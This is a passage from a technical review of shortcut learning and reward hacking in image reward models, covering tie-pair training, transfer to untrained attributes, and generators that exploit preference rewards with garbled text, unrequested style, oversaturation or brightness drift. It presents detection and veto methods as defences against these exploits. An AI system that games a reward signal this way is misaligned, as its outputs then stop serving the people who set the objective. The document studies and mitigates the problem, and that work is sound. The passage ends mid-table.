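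The tests for side effects are also weaker for images. Many text benchmarks include questions with correct answers, so a reward model that can no longer judge content will usually do worse on them. Beauty has no equivalent standard, so a fall in agreement with human ratings is as ambiguous after desensitising as it was after data augmentation. Only new ratings of controlled pairs can show what the fall means.

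One advantage of images is that they can be edited much more cleanly than text. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also change its tone or add a fact, but an unclipped saturation edit avoids that risk. An image experiment could therefore start with better pairs than any of these text studies had, although its labels would be less certain.

The missing experiment would train three copies of one scorer: one on human pairs alone, one with extra human pairs added, and one with the same number of tied saturation pairs added instead. People would also compare the two versions in each test pair, so that the scorer's remaining sensitivity could be compared with their preferences. The test set would have to be larger than the 100 pairs per attribute that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, which left uncertainties of about 10 to 15 points either way. Using 1,000 pairs per attribute would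 cut the uncertainty to about a third of that, which would be enough to detect an overcorrection as large as the one they measured for structure, if it is real.

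## Transfer to attributes that were never varied

Suppose the missing experiment shows that training on ties between muted and vivid copies of an image removes a scorer's preference for strong colour. The scorer might still favour film grain or a glossy finish, which a generator could exploit instead. Held-out attributes are those that the training pairs never vary and that developers use only for testing. If training on saturation also made the scorer less sensitive to held-out attributes, a developer could vary a few shortcuts in the training pairs and expect some protection from the rest.

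### Why an unvaried attribute counts as content

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, analysed networks that learn from pictures and their edited copies without any labels. In their model, a picture is x = f(c, s). The content, c, is whatever both versions share, the style, s, is whatever the edits can change, and f turns the two into pixels. A network g converts each picture into a list of numbers, and training minimises

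E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x′ is the edited copy. The first term is the average squared difference between the numbers for the two versions. H is entropy, which is larger when the numbers spread out more across different pictures. Without it, the network could reach a perfect first term by giving every picture the same numbers.

They prove that a network which minimises this loss keeps all the information about content and none about style, although it may encode the content in a different form. The proof needs several assumptions:

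- The edits never change the content.
- The function f is smooth and reversible, so two different combinations of content and style never give the same picture.
- The factors vary continuously, and nearly every combination of them can occur.
- Each style factor changes in some of the pairs, and can move to any nearby value when it does.
- The list has exactly as many numbers as there are content factors, and training reaches the true minimum with unlimited data.

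What counts as content depends only on the edits. If they change saturation but never grain, both versions of an image have the same grain. Keeping the grain adds nothing to the first term and increases the entropy, so the ideal network keeps it.

A reward model has no entropy term and outputs a single number, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will keep grain. But saturation ties don't train it to drop grain either, just as they left the composition weight unchanged in the earlier example. The human ratings alone then determine how strongly grain affects the score.

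To test real edits, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered pictures of seven kinds of object with known positions and colours. They trained networks on edited pairs and tried to recover each factor from the networks' outputs. In the table, 1 means perfect recovery, and guessing the kind of object would score 0.14.

| Edits in the training pairs | Kind of object | Object's position | Object's colour | Background colour |
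|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Crops removed position but left the background colour fully readable, as the theorem predicts for an unvaried attribute. With small crops, the network encoded the background colour and apparently nothing else, not even the kind of object. Adding colour distortion to the large crops fixed this but made position readable again. Spare capacity may be the reason, since von Kügelgen and colleagues found in simulations that a representation with too many dimensions also encodes style.

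The same experiment shows that an edit can affect a factor it was not meant to change. Changing the colours inside the 3D scene left the spotlight's position readable, at 0.91, but distorting the colours of the finished picture lowered that figure to 0.17. This is an unwelcome kind of transfer, because people may care where the light comes from.

### Pairs that vary only part of what matters

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, examined what happens when edited text pairs leave some useful clues unchanged. As in the pairs of Kaushik and colleagues, each edit changes the correct answer. If two clues both help to determine the answer but the editors only ever change one, the other stays the same while the answer changes. It therefore looks as irrelevant as a shortcut, and the model gives it less weight.

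In their linear example, a model trained on such incomplete edits ends up further from the ideal model than one trained on ordinary data if the edited clues carry less than about 77 per cent of the total strength of the true clues.

They tested this on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Each training set had 1,400 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three kinds of edited sentence.

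| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Pairs with replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on one narrow kind of edit helped with that kind and harmed the others. Training on replaced phrases transferred better to other kinds, probably because the category is broad enough to include many of the other changes. On a second task, answering yes-or-no questions, training on pairs with replaced words raised accuracy on inserted words from 57.1 to 66.8 per cent, so transfer between kinds of edit sometimes happens. Training on more kinds of edit, with the number of examples fixed, also improved accuracy on sentences from a different collection.

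In ordinary data, a "not" in the second sentence often signals a contradiction, and the edited pairs strengthened this shortcut. On a test where the shortcut misleads, accuracy was 49.6 per cent after training on the edited pairs and 57.5 per cent after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

Joshi and He's result suggests a risk for image rewards when pairs are meant to teach quality. If every such pair differs only in the hands or faces, the scorer may learn to give too little weight to lighting. The result doesn't show that saturation ties would have the same effect, because those ties carry no information about what makes one picture better.

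### Adding up what is left uncovered

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) calculates what happens when training covers some shortcuts and leaves others. It studies image classifiers, not reward models. In its theoretical model, each image contains one true signal and several shortcuts, each of which either agrees with the correct label or misleads. The signal and the shortcuts are independent of one another once the label is known.

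As in the lake example, ordinary training gives each clue a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right. Covering a shortcut means setting it at random in every training image and keeping the label, which is closer to random jitter than to tie labels. Its weight then falls to zero. The classifier's margin on an image is

M = true signal + uncovered shortcuts that agree − uncovered shortcuts that mislead,

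and the classifier is right whenever M is above zero.

Suppose the true signal has a weight of 1.0, saturation 1.5 and sharpness 1.2. There are four kinds of image:

| Saturation | Sharpness | M, nothing covered | M, saturation covered | M, both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| agrees | misleads | 1.3 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| misleads | agrees | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| misleads | misleads | −1.7 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

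Covering saturation raises the worst margin from −1.7 to −0.2. But the margin for images with helpful saturation and misleading sharpness falls from 1.3 to −0.2, so the classifier now gets them wrong. Sharpness still has a weight of 1.2, but it has more influence because saturation no longer outweighs it. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

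In this model, covering another shortcut never makes the worst case worse. The classifier classifies every kind of image correctly once the true signal outweighs all the uncovered shortcuts together. If sharpness had a weight of 0.9, covering saturation alone would be enough.

The sum also applies to a linear reward model that compares pairs, where M is the better picture's score minus the other's. A sharpness weight of 0.9 does not harm the classifier, but a generator that can keep adding sharpness can still exploit that weight.

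### Experiments with several shortcuts

Alavi tested the rule on small photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, accuracy was 99.2 per cent on similar images but zero on the worst group, where shortcuts pointed to the wrong label. Covering all four raised accuracy on the worst group to 70.9 per cent, close to the roughly 73 per cent achievable from the animals alone.

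As predicted, covering one more shortcut often lowered accuracy. The drop averaged 32.7 points when the newly covered shortcut had been helpful and another, uncovered one was misleading. Groups in which every misleading shortcut was covered were predicted to be unaffected, but they lost 8.5 points. The network sometimes made mistakes about the animal itself, which helpful shortcuts had been correcting.

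Alavi then added four more shortcuts but covered only the original four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the new shortcuts misled the model. It dropped clearly in 11 of the 15 groups of such images and rose in none. Alavi concludes that this rules out transfer to uncovered shortcuts.

That conclusion is too strong. The result rules out enough transfer to solve the problem, but partial transfer could have occurred without affecting the accuracy. Suppose that covering saturation in the worked example also lowered the weight of sharpness from 1.2 to 1.1. The margin on images with helpful saturation and misleading sharpness would still fall from 1.3 to −0.1, and the classifier would still go from right to wrong. A test of transfer has to measure how much the output changes when only the uncovered attribute changes. The artificial shortcuts were also quite unlike one another,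 so they were less likely to share features than sharpness and local contrast are.

The effect was smaller on more realistic images. Alavi pasted photographs of land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds and added a watermark to some of the images. Both the background and the watermark were linked to the kind of bird. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Covered in training | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
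|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 |
| Background | 93.5 | not compared here | 93.4 |
| Watermark | not compared here | 86.2 | 85.8 |

With both covered, accuracy on the worst group reached 98.2 per cent. The network was already trained on a large collection of photographs, so it recognised birds well and relied less on shortcuts than the cat-and-dog network. Image rewards built on CLIP are probably more like the bird network, at least for shortcuts that CLIP can separate from content.

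The effect also appears with methods that don't edit images. In a collection of car photographs, both the background and a nearby object predicted the type of car. One established method retrains the network with extra weight on the images it first got wrong. This reduced the accuracy lost to a misleading background from 8.3 to 1.2 points but increased the accuracy lost to a misleading object from 10.1 to 16.4 points.

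Alavi also proves a limit on what any method can learn from labelled images alone. If there is one true signal and one shortcut, a second explanation that swaps their roles can fit the same data. On images where the signal and the shortcut disagree, every classifier that is right under one explanation is wrong under the other. A scorer therefore can't learn from ratings alone that grain is a shortcut and composition is not. That information has to come from edited pairs, new ratings or an assumption about how the two differ.

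The PEEL method adds coverage step by step. It tries a list of candidate edits, measures how far each moves the classifier's output, and compares this with the effect of edits known to be irrelevant. After a check of 50 examples of each promising edit, it retrains the classifier on the good ones and repeats the search. It stops when no candidate moves the output more than the irrelevant edits do.

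PEEL found all eight artificial shortcuts. A simpler test, which looked for changes in the classifier's decision, found none in three of five runs because when one shortcut was changed, the others kept the decision the same. A developer looking for shortcuts in an image reward model should likewise record changes in the score, not only changes in which picture wins.

### When a bad edit passes the check

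In Alavi's model, a false accept is an edited image that keeps its label although the edit has reversed the true signal. This weakens the signal. A signal with a weight of 1.0 is right in 73.1 per cent of images, but with 10 per cent false accepts it appears to be right in only 68.5 per cent, and its weight falls to 0.78. When saturation is covered and sharpness is not, the worst margin then drops from −0.2 to −0.42.

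The classifier stays right on every kind of image as long as the share of false accepts is below

(p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where p is the share of images in which the true signal is right, and R is the total weight of the uncovered shortcuts. With everything covered, R is 0 and the limit is 50 per cent. If a shortcut with a weight of 0.5 remains, the limit is about 23.5 per cent. Better coverage therefore allows more mistakes in the edits.

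The damage can be far worse if training continues until the classifier fits every example. In a simulation where the uncovered shortcut always agreed with the label, one false accept among 1,000 images reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero. If even one image contradicts the shortcut, the classifier still uses the true signal to some extent. Human ratings contain many such counterexamples, so this result is unlikely in a reward model, but it is a good reason to stop training before the model fits every label.

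In the bird experiment, Alavi made false accepts by replacing the bird with one of the other class and keeping the original label. When training covered only the background, 5 per cent false accepts cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. Training that covered both shortcuts tolerated more false accepts. A consistency penalty made the damage worse. With 10 per cent false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9 per cent with the penalty and 96.9 per cent without it.

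Careless framing pairs could increase the influence of attributes unrelated to framing, such as grain. Labelling a bad crop as a tie with the original can weaken the reward model's response to real content, and shortcuts that the pairs don't cover then affect the reward relatively more.

Edits can also fail by changing too little, which leaves the intended attribute uncovered. When Alavi used an image generator to replace backgrounds, only 14 to 43 per cent of the accepted edits changed the background between land and water. On the car photographs, accuracy on the worst group was 72.0 per cent with generated edits and 94.1 per cent with exact ones.

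### Robustness to edits that training never used

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* provides the main opposing evidence. Its method for text, CROME, aims to protect a reward model from shortcuts that nobody has identified. For each question, a language model lists the qualities of a good answer, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of those qualities, and the better version becomes the winner. CROME adds the tied pairs described earlier, which match two answers with an unrelated question. A filter keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

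In this study, "unseen" refers to the edits in reWordBench, a set of tests that alter the wording or format of questions and answers without changing which answer is better. The edits include paraphrases, odd spacing around punctuation and irrelevant code at the end. CROME never trained on these edits, but its training answers naturally differed in wording and format, so those attributes weren't necessarily constant during training.

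The table compares CROME with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also uses answers to unrelated questions. All three start from the same language model, and the figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| RewardBench, correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |
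| New pairs like the training data | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

More data doesn't explain CROME's advantage over RRM, since RRM with 50 per cent more examples still reached only 64.5 per cent on reWordBench. CROME beat RRM on 21 of the 23 edits, but three edits account for about 60 per cent of the total gain, and the median gain was 5.6 points.

CROME's accuracy on answers with appended code was 31.1 points lower than RRM's. When both were built on a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B, CROME's was 19.8 points higher. The method therefore seems to help with unseen edits on average, but its effect on any particular edit is hard to predict.

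The result for shorter answers is impressive, but length wasn't truly held out. One of the paper's examples rewrites an answer to be more concise, so some training pairs rewarded brevity directly.

Most of the benefit on unseen edits seems to come from the quality pairs. With those alone, CROME beat RRM by 9.2 points on reWordBench. Adding ties on unrelated questions reduced that lead to 8.1 points, although it increased the lead on RewardBench from 3.5 to 5.4. Ties between a good answer and a bad one rewritten to match its content gave the largest lead on reWordBench, at 12.5 points. The paper's statement that every kind of tie outperformed the quality pairs alone therefore doesn't hold for reWordBench.

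Alavi's sum can explain how quality pairs help without any transfer. Suppose they raise the weight of the true signal from 1.0 to 3.0 and leave saturation at 1.5 and sharpness at 1.2. The worst margin rises from −1.7 to 0.3, so the model is right on every kind of image, even though both shortcuts affect its output as much as before. reWordBench mainly measures whether the reward model still picks the better answer, so a higher score could come from either a stronger signal or a weaker shortcut.

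*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also gives a theoretical argument for CROME, with more detail in an earlier version. If two answers differ only in one true quality, every shortcut is the same in both and can't explain why one is better. Under ideal conditions, the number of examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible shortcuts.

Those conditions include qualities that are either present or absent, a true reward that depends only on those qualities, and edits that change one quality and nothing else. A change in quality also must not cause the shortcuts to change. Pictures break several of these conditions. Better lighting changes colour and contrast, and people count colour as part of a picture's quality.

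An image version would still be worth trying. Pairs could differ in the anatomy of a hand, the direction of a shadow or the number of requested objects, and would need to cover many qualities, given what Joshi and He found. An aesthetic predictor could use such pairs if one version is better regardless of the prompt, but it couldn't use ties on unrelated prompts.

### When transfer is plausible

Training on one attribute can affect another if the scorer detects both through the same features. For example, unsharp masking can increase either sharpness or local contrast. A narrow blur strengthens fine detail, and a much wider blur strengthens the contrast between neighbouring areas. A scorer that rewards strong edges will probably respond to both changes.

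For a scorer whose last layer is linear, the amount of transfer can be calculated. Let a be the change in score caused by sharpening, and b the change caused by a second edit. Each edit also moves the embedding in some direction, and c measures how similar the two directions are, from 1 for identical through 0 for unrelated to −1 for opposite. Scale both edits so that they move the embedding by the same distance, which counts as 1. If ties on sharpness change the last layer just enough to remove its response to sharpening, the response to the second edit becomes

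b − ac.

The result depends heavily on c, as these examples with a = 1.2 show:

| Second edit | c | Response before | Response after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares most features with sharpness | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Shares none | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Moves the embedding partly the opposite way | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Shares some features, but the scorer dislikes it | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.98 |

Film grain could be like the last example. Grain and sharpening both add fine detail, so a scorer that rewards crisp detail may partly reward grain even if it penalises grain overall. Removing the reward for detail would then almost double the net penalty. HPSv3 already scores grainy photographs below clean ones, so a developer who made it less sensitive to sharpness would need to check that this gap hadn't widened.

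Saturation and grain have much less in common. Black-and-white grain adds the same amount to red, green and blue, so it changes the grey value, which the saturation edit preserves, and leaves the differences between the channels unchanged. CLIP's embedding could still mix the two, but the edits give no reason to expect transfer. A glossy finish adds bright highlights and smooth surfaces, so it probably overlaps more with contrast and sharpness than with saturation.

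The features a network detects also depend on its training data. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) studied shortcuts based on spatial frequency, which describes how finely patterns repeat across a picture. They found that a network could still recognise container ships and Siamese cats when only 5 per cent of the frequencies remained. It also tended to classify other pictures as ships or cats when they were filtered to the same frequencies.

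The networks could rely on coarse or fine frequencies, depending on which best separated the classes. Larger networks and standard data augmentation didn't fully remove such shortcuts. So when two edits affect the same frequencies, training on one may reduce sensitivity to the other in some scorers but not in others.

A developer can estimate c before training by making both edits to a few hundred pictures and comparing the average changes in their embeddings. The developer should repeat this for different kinds of scene, because the changes can point in opposite directions for landscapes and portraits, which an overall average can hide. The formula no longer applies exactly if training also changes earlier layers, and training on the human pairs can undo changes to the weights, so the developer still has to test whether transfer occurs.

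### A leave-one-attribute-out test

The test involves training several versions of a scorer, each with one attribute left out of its ties, and measuring how each version responds to its missing attribute. Saturation, sharpness, local contrast, centring, film grain and glossy finish would be a reasonable starting set. Every version starts from the same CLIP model and uses the same 20,000 human pairs, and the versions differ only in 6,000 additional pairs.

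| Version | Additional pairs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6,000 more human pairs | shows the effect of extra data |
| Placebo | 6,000 ties between differently processed copies, with none of the six attributes changed | shows the effect of tie training itself |
| Leave-one-out, six versions | 1,200 ties for each of the other five attributes | tests transfer to the missing attribute |
| Full coverage | 1,000 ties for each of the six attributes | shows what direct training achieves |

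Training each version five times takes 45 runs. Keeping the total number of ties the same prevents the full-coverage version from benefiting just from having more ties.

The training pairs may also vary the held-out attribute by accident. Sharpening amplifies noise, for example, so sharpness ties could vary grain slightly even in the version meant to leave grain out. Developers should measure all six attributes in every pair and remove pairs in which the held-out attribute changes noticeably.

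Shrinking a picture from 1024 to 224 pixels would reduce independent pixel noise with a standard deviation of 10 to about 2, so the test grain has to be coarse enough to remain visible after shrinking. Gloss is hard to add with a formula because highlights depend on shape and light. Rendered 3D scenes are cleaner, since a developer can change how shiny a surface is while keeping the objects, camera and lights fixed. People should also rate a sample of all the test pairs.

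The main measurement is the excess response, S. This is the average score difference between the two versions of a test picture, minus the difference that would match people's preferences, divided by the typical score gap in human pairs. The share of the possible improvement that transfers is then

T = (S_placebo − S_left out) / (S_placebo − S_full).

T is 1 if leaving the attribute out made no difference, and 0 if there was no transfer. Suppose S is 0.80 for the placebo version and 0.10 with full coverage. If the version that never varied grain has an S of 0.75, T is 0.07. If its S is 0.24, T is 0.8. If its S rises to 1.00, T is −0.29, and training on the other attributes has made the problem worse. T is useful only if direct training clearly reduces the excess response, because otherwise its denominator is close to zero.

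Test pictures also need placebo edits, which should use the same operation as the real edit. One of Alavi's searches for shortcuts used slight changes of brightness and blur as the comparison, and it wrongly identified 10 of 30 irrelevant edits as shortcuts. It wrongly identified none when the comparison was a replacement of the same kind, such as one land background for another. For grain, a suitable placebo is a new random pattern of the same strength. For centring, it is moving the subject to the other side of the picture, equally far from the middle.

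Developers should also test for the Whac-a-Mole effect. They can mildly edit human pairs so that the covered attributes favour the winner and the missing one favours the loser. According to Alavi's sum, accuracy on these pairs will fall after leave-one-out training if the missing attribute still has its old weight. The average accuracy over all pairs could hide this fall.

| Result for the missing attribute | Interpretation |
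|---|---|
| S falls well below the placebo version's, even for attributes unlike the covered ones, and accuracy on human pairs holds | evidence for broad transfer |
| S falls only when a similar attribute is covered, such as sharpness for local contrast | transfer through shared features |
| S stays the same while the response to covered attributes nearly disappears | evidence against transfer |
| S grows | training on the other attributes has made this one worse |
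| S falls, but so does the response to serious damage, such as a missing head | the scorer has become less sensitive in general |
| Accuracy improves, but S stays the same | a stronger true signal, without transfer |

Testing thousands of pictures makes the estimate for each attribute more precise, but there are still only six attributes. Even if all six showed clear transfer and were a random sample of possible shortcuts, the share of shortcuts that transfer could be as low as 61 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The sample also isn't random, since developers choose attributes they have thought of and know how to edit. At least one attribute should therefore come from someone outside the project and stay hidden until training is finished. If developers adjust the ties in response to a result on grain, grain is no longer held out.

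## Optimising a generator against the adjusted reward

The leave-one-attribute-out test measures how a scorer responds to edited copies of ordinary pictures. A generator trained against that scorer soon makes pictures unlike those in the test, so the scorer can pass every pair test and still reward something people dislike.

### Why pair tests miss some exploits

Suppose a developer trains a scorer on ties with saturation factors from 0.67 to 1.5, and this removes 88 per cent of the saturation weight in the lake example. The score then rises by 0.83 points per unit of saturation instead of 6.9. On a test pair at 0.82 and 1.22, the scores differ by only 0.33 points. But a generator that moves from 1.1 to 2.0 gains 0.75 points, and the pairs do not prevent it from increasing saturation further.

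Attributes can also combine. Let s be the saturation factor and k the sharpness factor, and suppose the score contains the term

5(s − 1)(k − 1).

This term is zero if a picture has either ordinary sharpness (k = 1) or ordinary saturation, however much the other changes. When test pictures vary in sharpness, adding saturation raises the scores of crisp pictures and lowers those of soft ones, so the average response is close to zero. But a picture with both factors at 1.5 gains 1.25 points, and one with both at 2 gains 5.

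A developer can look for such combinations by making four versions of each test picture: one unedited, one more saturated, one sharper, and one with both edits. The quantity to calculate is

r(both) − r(saturation only) − r(sharpness only) + r(neither),

which is 1.25 in this example at a dose of 1.5. Six attributes already form 15 pairs and 20 triples, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A generator can also exploit attributes that the training pairs never covered.

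### Five million votes and a small amount of jitter

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* optimises a generator against a reward model built from Arena votes. To make the score less sensitive to low-level image statistics, it uses jitter that changes brightness, contrast and saturation by no more than 5 per cent, shifts hue slightly and adds faint noise.

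The study does not compare this reward model with one trained without jitter, so the effect of the jitter is unknown. The jitter was probably too weak to remove a real preference for saturation. In the lake example, even the jitter that narrows the gap most changes saturation factors of 1.1 and 0.9 to 1.045 and 0.945, so the winner is still more saturated in the same 80 pairs.

The researchers used this reward model alone to train FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters. The score kept rising, but picture quality, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, soon levelled off and then fell. The same happened with PickScore. The best of five checkpoints trained with the Arena reward beat the untrained generator in only 50.7 per cent of comparisons. On a second generator, Ideogram 4, the best checkpoint won 26.6 per cent, although its training also included a reward for correct lettering.

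The generator mainly failed by adding generic decoration and leaving out things the prompt had asked for. With the Arena reward, its pictures remained at least as attractive as the untrained generator's but followed the prompt less and less well. The researchers did not measure colour, so the result is not evidence that the jitter failed to control saturation. It does show that a preference reward can fail in other ways, however insensitive to colour it is.

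### Cancelling the reward when a known exploit appears

The researchers then added two checklists, which a vision-language model answered for each picture. One covers whether the picture contains everything the prompt requested. The other is for things the user did not want, and applies only to prompts that leave little room for additions. The researchers rescaled the preference score and the checklist scores so that none would dominate because of its units.

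Next, they examined 205 failures of the best generator trained this way and found two recurring exploits. Some pictures contained garbled or unrequested text, and others looked like photographs although the prompt had asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. One detector checks for garbled text using only the picture. Another checks for photographic style by comparing the picture with one that the untrained generator made from the same prompt, and it runs only when the prompt asks for a non-photographic style.

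If either detector finds its exploit, it vetoes any positive preference reward. With z as the rescaled preference score, the rule is

z′ = z − v × max(z, 0),

where v is 1 if a detector fires and 0 otherwise. A picture with a score of 1.5 and garbled text therefore gets 0, while one with −0.5 keeps its −0.5. Avoiding the exploit earns nothing extra. When the researchers instead gave points for passing the detectors, the win rate was only 52.6 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent for the veto. Points for passing create another score for the generator to exploit.

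The table shows how often each version of FLUX.2-dev beat the untrained generator, as a percentage. The researchers used Gemini to choose the best checkpoint, so GPT-5.4 is the more independent judge.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Preference and checklists | 64.2 | 56.1 |
| Preference, checklists and vetoes | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| Average of the weights of the previous two | 66.0 | 57.2 |

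The checklists produced most of the improvement. The vetoes made no clear difference to the overall win rate, but clean lettering accounted for 9 per cent of the generator's wins with them and 3 per cent without. This difference may explain why averaging the weights of the two generators worked better than using either one alone.

Human votes on the Arena leaderboard support this ranking. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1132.8 to 1190.3 with the checklists and to 1202.1 after the averaging. The total gain of 69 points corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of comparisons with the untrained generator. The last 12 points are within the margins of error of about 13 points either way. The researchers used no vetoes for Ideogram 4 because they found no clear exploit, and its score rose from 1204 to 1223.5.

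A veto could also limit saturation by cancelling any positive preference reward when a picture's colourfulness exceeds, say, 1.25 times that of the picture the generator made for the same prompt before optimisation. The veto would not apply to prompts that specify vivid colour. The generator could still increase saturation up to the limit, so human ratings of counterfactual pairs should determine that limit.

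### Measuring drift during training

To notice such an exploit, a developer has to measure the pictures as well as their scores. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, tracked five statistics, each calculated per image and then averaged:

| Statistic | Calculation, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Brightness | average grey value |
| Saturation | average of (largest channel − smallest channel) / largest channel |
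| Contrast | standard deviation of the grey values |
| Colourfulness | Hasler and Süsstrunk's measure |
| Whiteness | average of the smallest channel |

A developer who tracks only saturation could mistake an overexposed picture for one with more restrained colours. For example, adding 55 to each channel of an orange pixel with values of 200, 100 and 50 lowers its saturation from 0.75 to 0.59, but raises its brightness from 0.49 to 0.70 and its whiteness from 0.20 to 0.41. If the same change applies to the whole picture without clipping, contrast and colourfulness stay the same.

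Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained four generators with ImageReward at three strengths. They made 3,000 pictures at each checkpoint, using the same starting noise every time, and compared them with 3,000 real photographs. Stronger training corrected some malformed objects but also made the pictures noticeably brighter and whiter. This fits the earlier observation that ImageReward favours overexposed regions.

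They also tried a sampling method that exaggerates the difference between the trained generator and its starting point. For one generator, the highest average brightness rose from about 0.6 to about 0.7. Across the generators, this method gave the highest reward scores and the worst-looking pictures.

None of the five statistics measures sharpness or framing. To cover the attributes in this reference, a developer would add maximum local variation, measured noise, and the subject's size and distance from the centre. Recording the change for each prompt also helps, because the average barely changes if half the pictures gain 20 per cent in saturation and the other half lose 20 per cent.

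### What the Swap-Pair study found about saturation

*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the few published saturation figures from a long training run. Its reward, Swap-Pair, uses a vision-language model to compare pictures two at a time. The model judges each pair in both orders, which cancels its preference for the picture shown first. There are eight pictures for each prompt, and a picture's reward is the fraction of the other seven that it beats, with ties counted as half.

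After 600 training steps, the average saturation of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was 1.4 per cent higher than before. It rose by 1.2 per cent when the judge's answers counted as simple votes, and by 0.9 per cent when the judge ranked all eight pictures at once. With Swap-Pair, the diversity of the pictures fell to 94 per cent of its original level. HPSv2.1 scored the trained generator higher than the original on 74.3 per cent of prompts.

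This is encouraging, because training improved the pictures on several measures with almost no change in average colour. It doesn't show that the pairwise reward prevented the drift, because all three runs also used a KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the original generator, ten times as strong as in the public settings they started from. Chang and colleagues don't report saturation figures for generators trained on HPSv2.1 or PickScore with the same penalty, which would be the natural comparison.

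HPSv2.1 scored pictures from the generator trained on its own scores above the original generator's on 83.6 per cent of prompts. For the Swap-Pair generator, trained for the same 200 steps, the figure was 66.4 per cent. But five raters who compared the two trained generators directly on 300 prompts chose the Swap-Pair picture in 58.1 per cent of judgements.

Training with random rewards is another useful control for measuring drift. Three such runs produced generators whose images HPSv2.1 scored higher than the original's on only 42.2 per cent of prompts. In an earlier pilot with the weaker public penalty and few pictures per step, every kind of reward led to a painterly texture, which Chang and colleagues attribute to noisy updates from too few pictures. A rise in measured sharpness during training therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward caused it. A developer can better isolate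 the reward's effect by subtracting the change seen in an otherwise identical run with random rewards, much as a placebo edit helps isolate the effect of saturation.

### Correcting the generator before preference training

Beltran-Velez and colleagues also tested a way to reduce drift. They argue that preference training often has to repair malformed objects as well as adjust style, and that training strongly enough to make the repairs also pushes colour and brightness too far. They therefore repair the generator first, without using human preferences.

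A classifier learns to distinguish real photographs from generated ones, using the features of a frozen image model. Its output is the generator's reward, so the generator learns to make pictures that look more like the photographs. Preference training with ImageReward starts from this corrected generator.

At similar levels of drift in the five statistics, generators corrected before preference training generally reached higher HPSv2 scores than those trained directly with ImageReward. Their pictures also became less bright and white as preference training grew stronger. HPSv2 was not the training reward, but it favours strong colour, so the scores alone don't prove that people would prefer the pictures. The example pictures do show more coherent objects and more natural colour.

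The generator can exploit the classifier's reward too. At high strength, its pictures became less varied. A classifier trained from scratch identified generated pictures with 95 per cent accuracy but gave the worst results as a reward, probably because it relied on traces that people don't notice. Such traces resemble the cue that distinguishes edited images from originals in counterfactual pairs.

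### Scoring one picture with two prompts

SRPO, the method that Shen and colleagues introduce in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, changes how training uses a scorer. It scores the same picture with two versions of the prompt, one beginning with a desired quality such as "realistic" and the other with an unwanted one. The reward is the difference,

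r(x, p₁) − r(x, p₂).

With the score split into a(x) + m(x, p) as before, this becomes

m(x, p₁) − m(x, p₂).

The picture-only part, a(x), cancels as it did in CrossPairs, but here this means that the generator can't collect a colour bonus.

The cancellation is rarely complete. If extra saturation raises the match with "realistic photo" by 0.9 and with "CG render" by 0.8, the relative reward still rises by 0.1. If the match with "CG render" rose by 1.1 instead, the relative reward would fall by 0.2 and favour muted pictures. A developer could calculate the relative reward for both versions of many saturation pairs and choose phrases for which the difference is close to zero.

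Shen and colleagues also describe a version with the reward k × r(x, p₁) + (1 − k) × r(x, p₂). The two weights add up to 1, so a(x) keeps its full weight in the reward. Increasing k only makes a(x) smaller relative to the difference between the two prompts' scores.

Shen and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.1-dev using HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Ten trained annotators and three experts evaluated pictures generated from 500 prompts, and the table gives the percentage rated excellent. DanceGRPO is an existing reinforcement learning method, and Direct-Align is Shen and colleagues' own training procedure without the relative reward.

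| Training | HPSv2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
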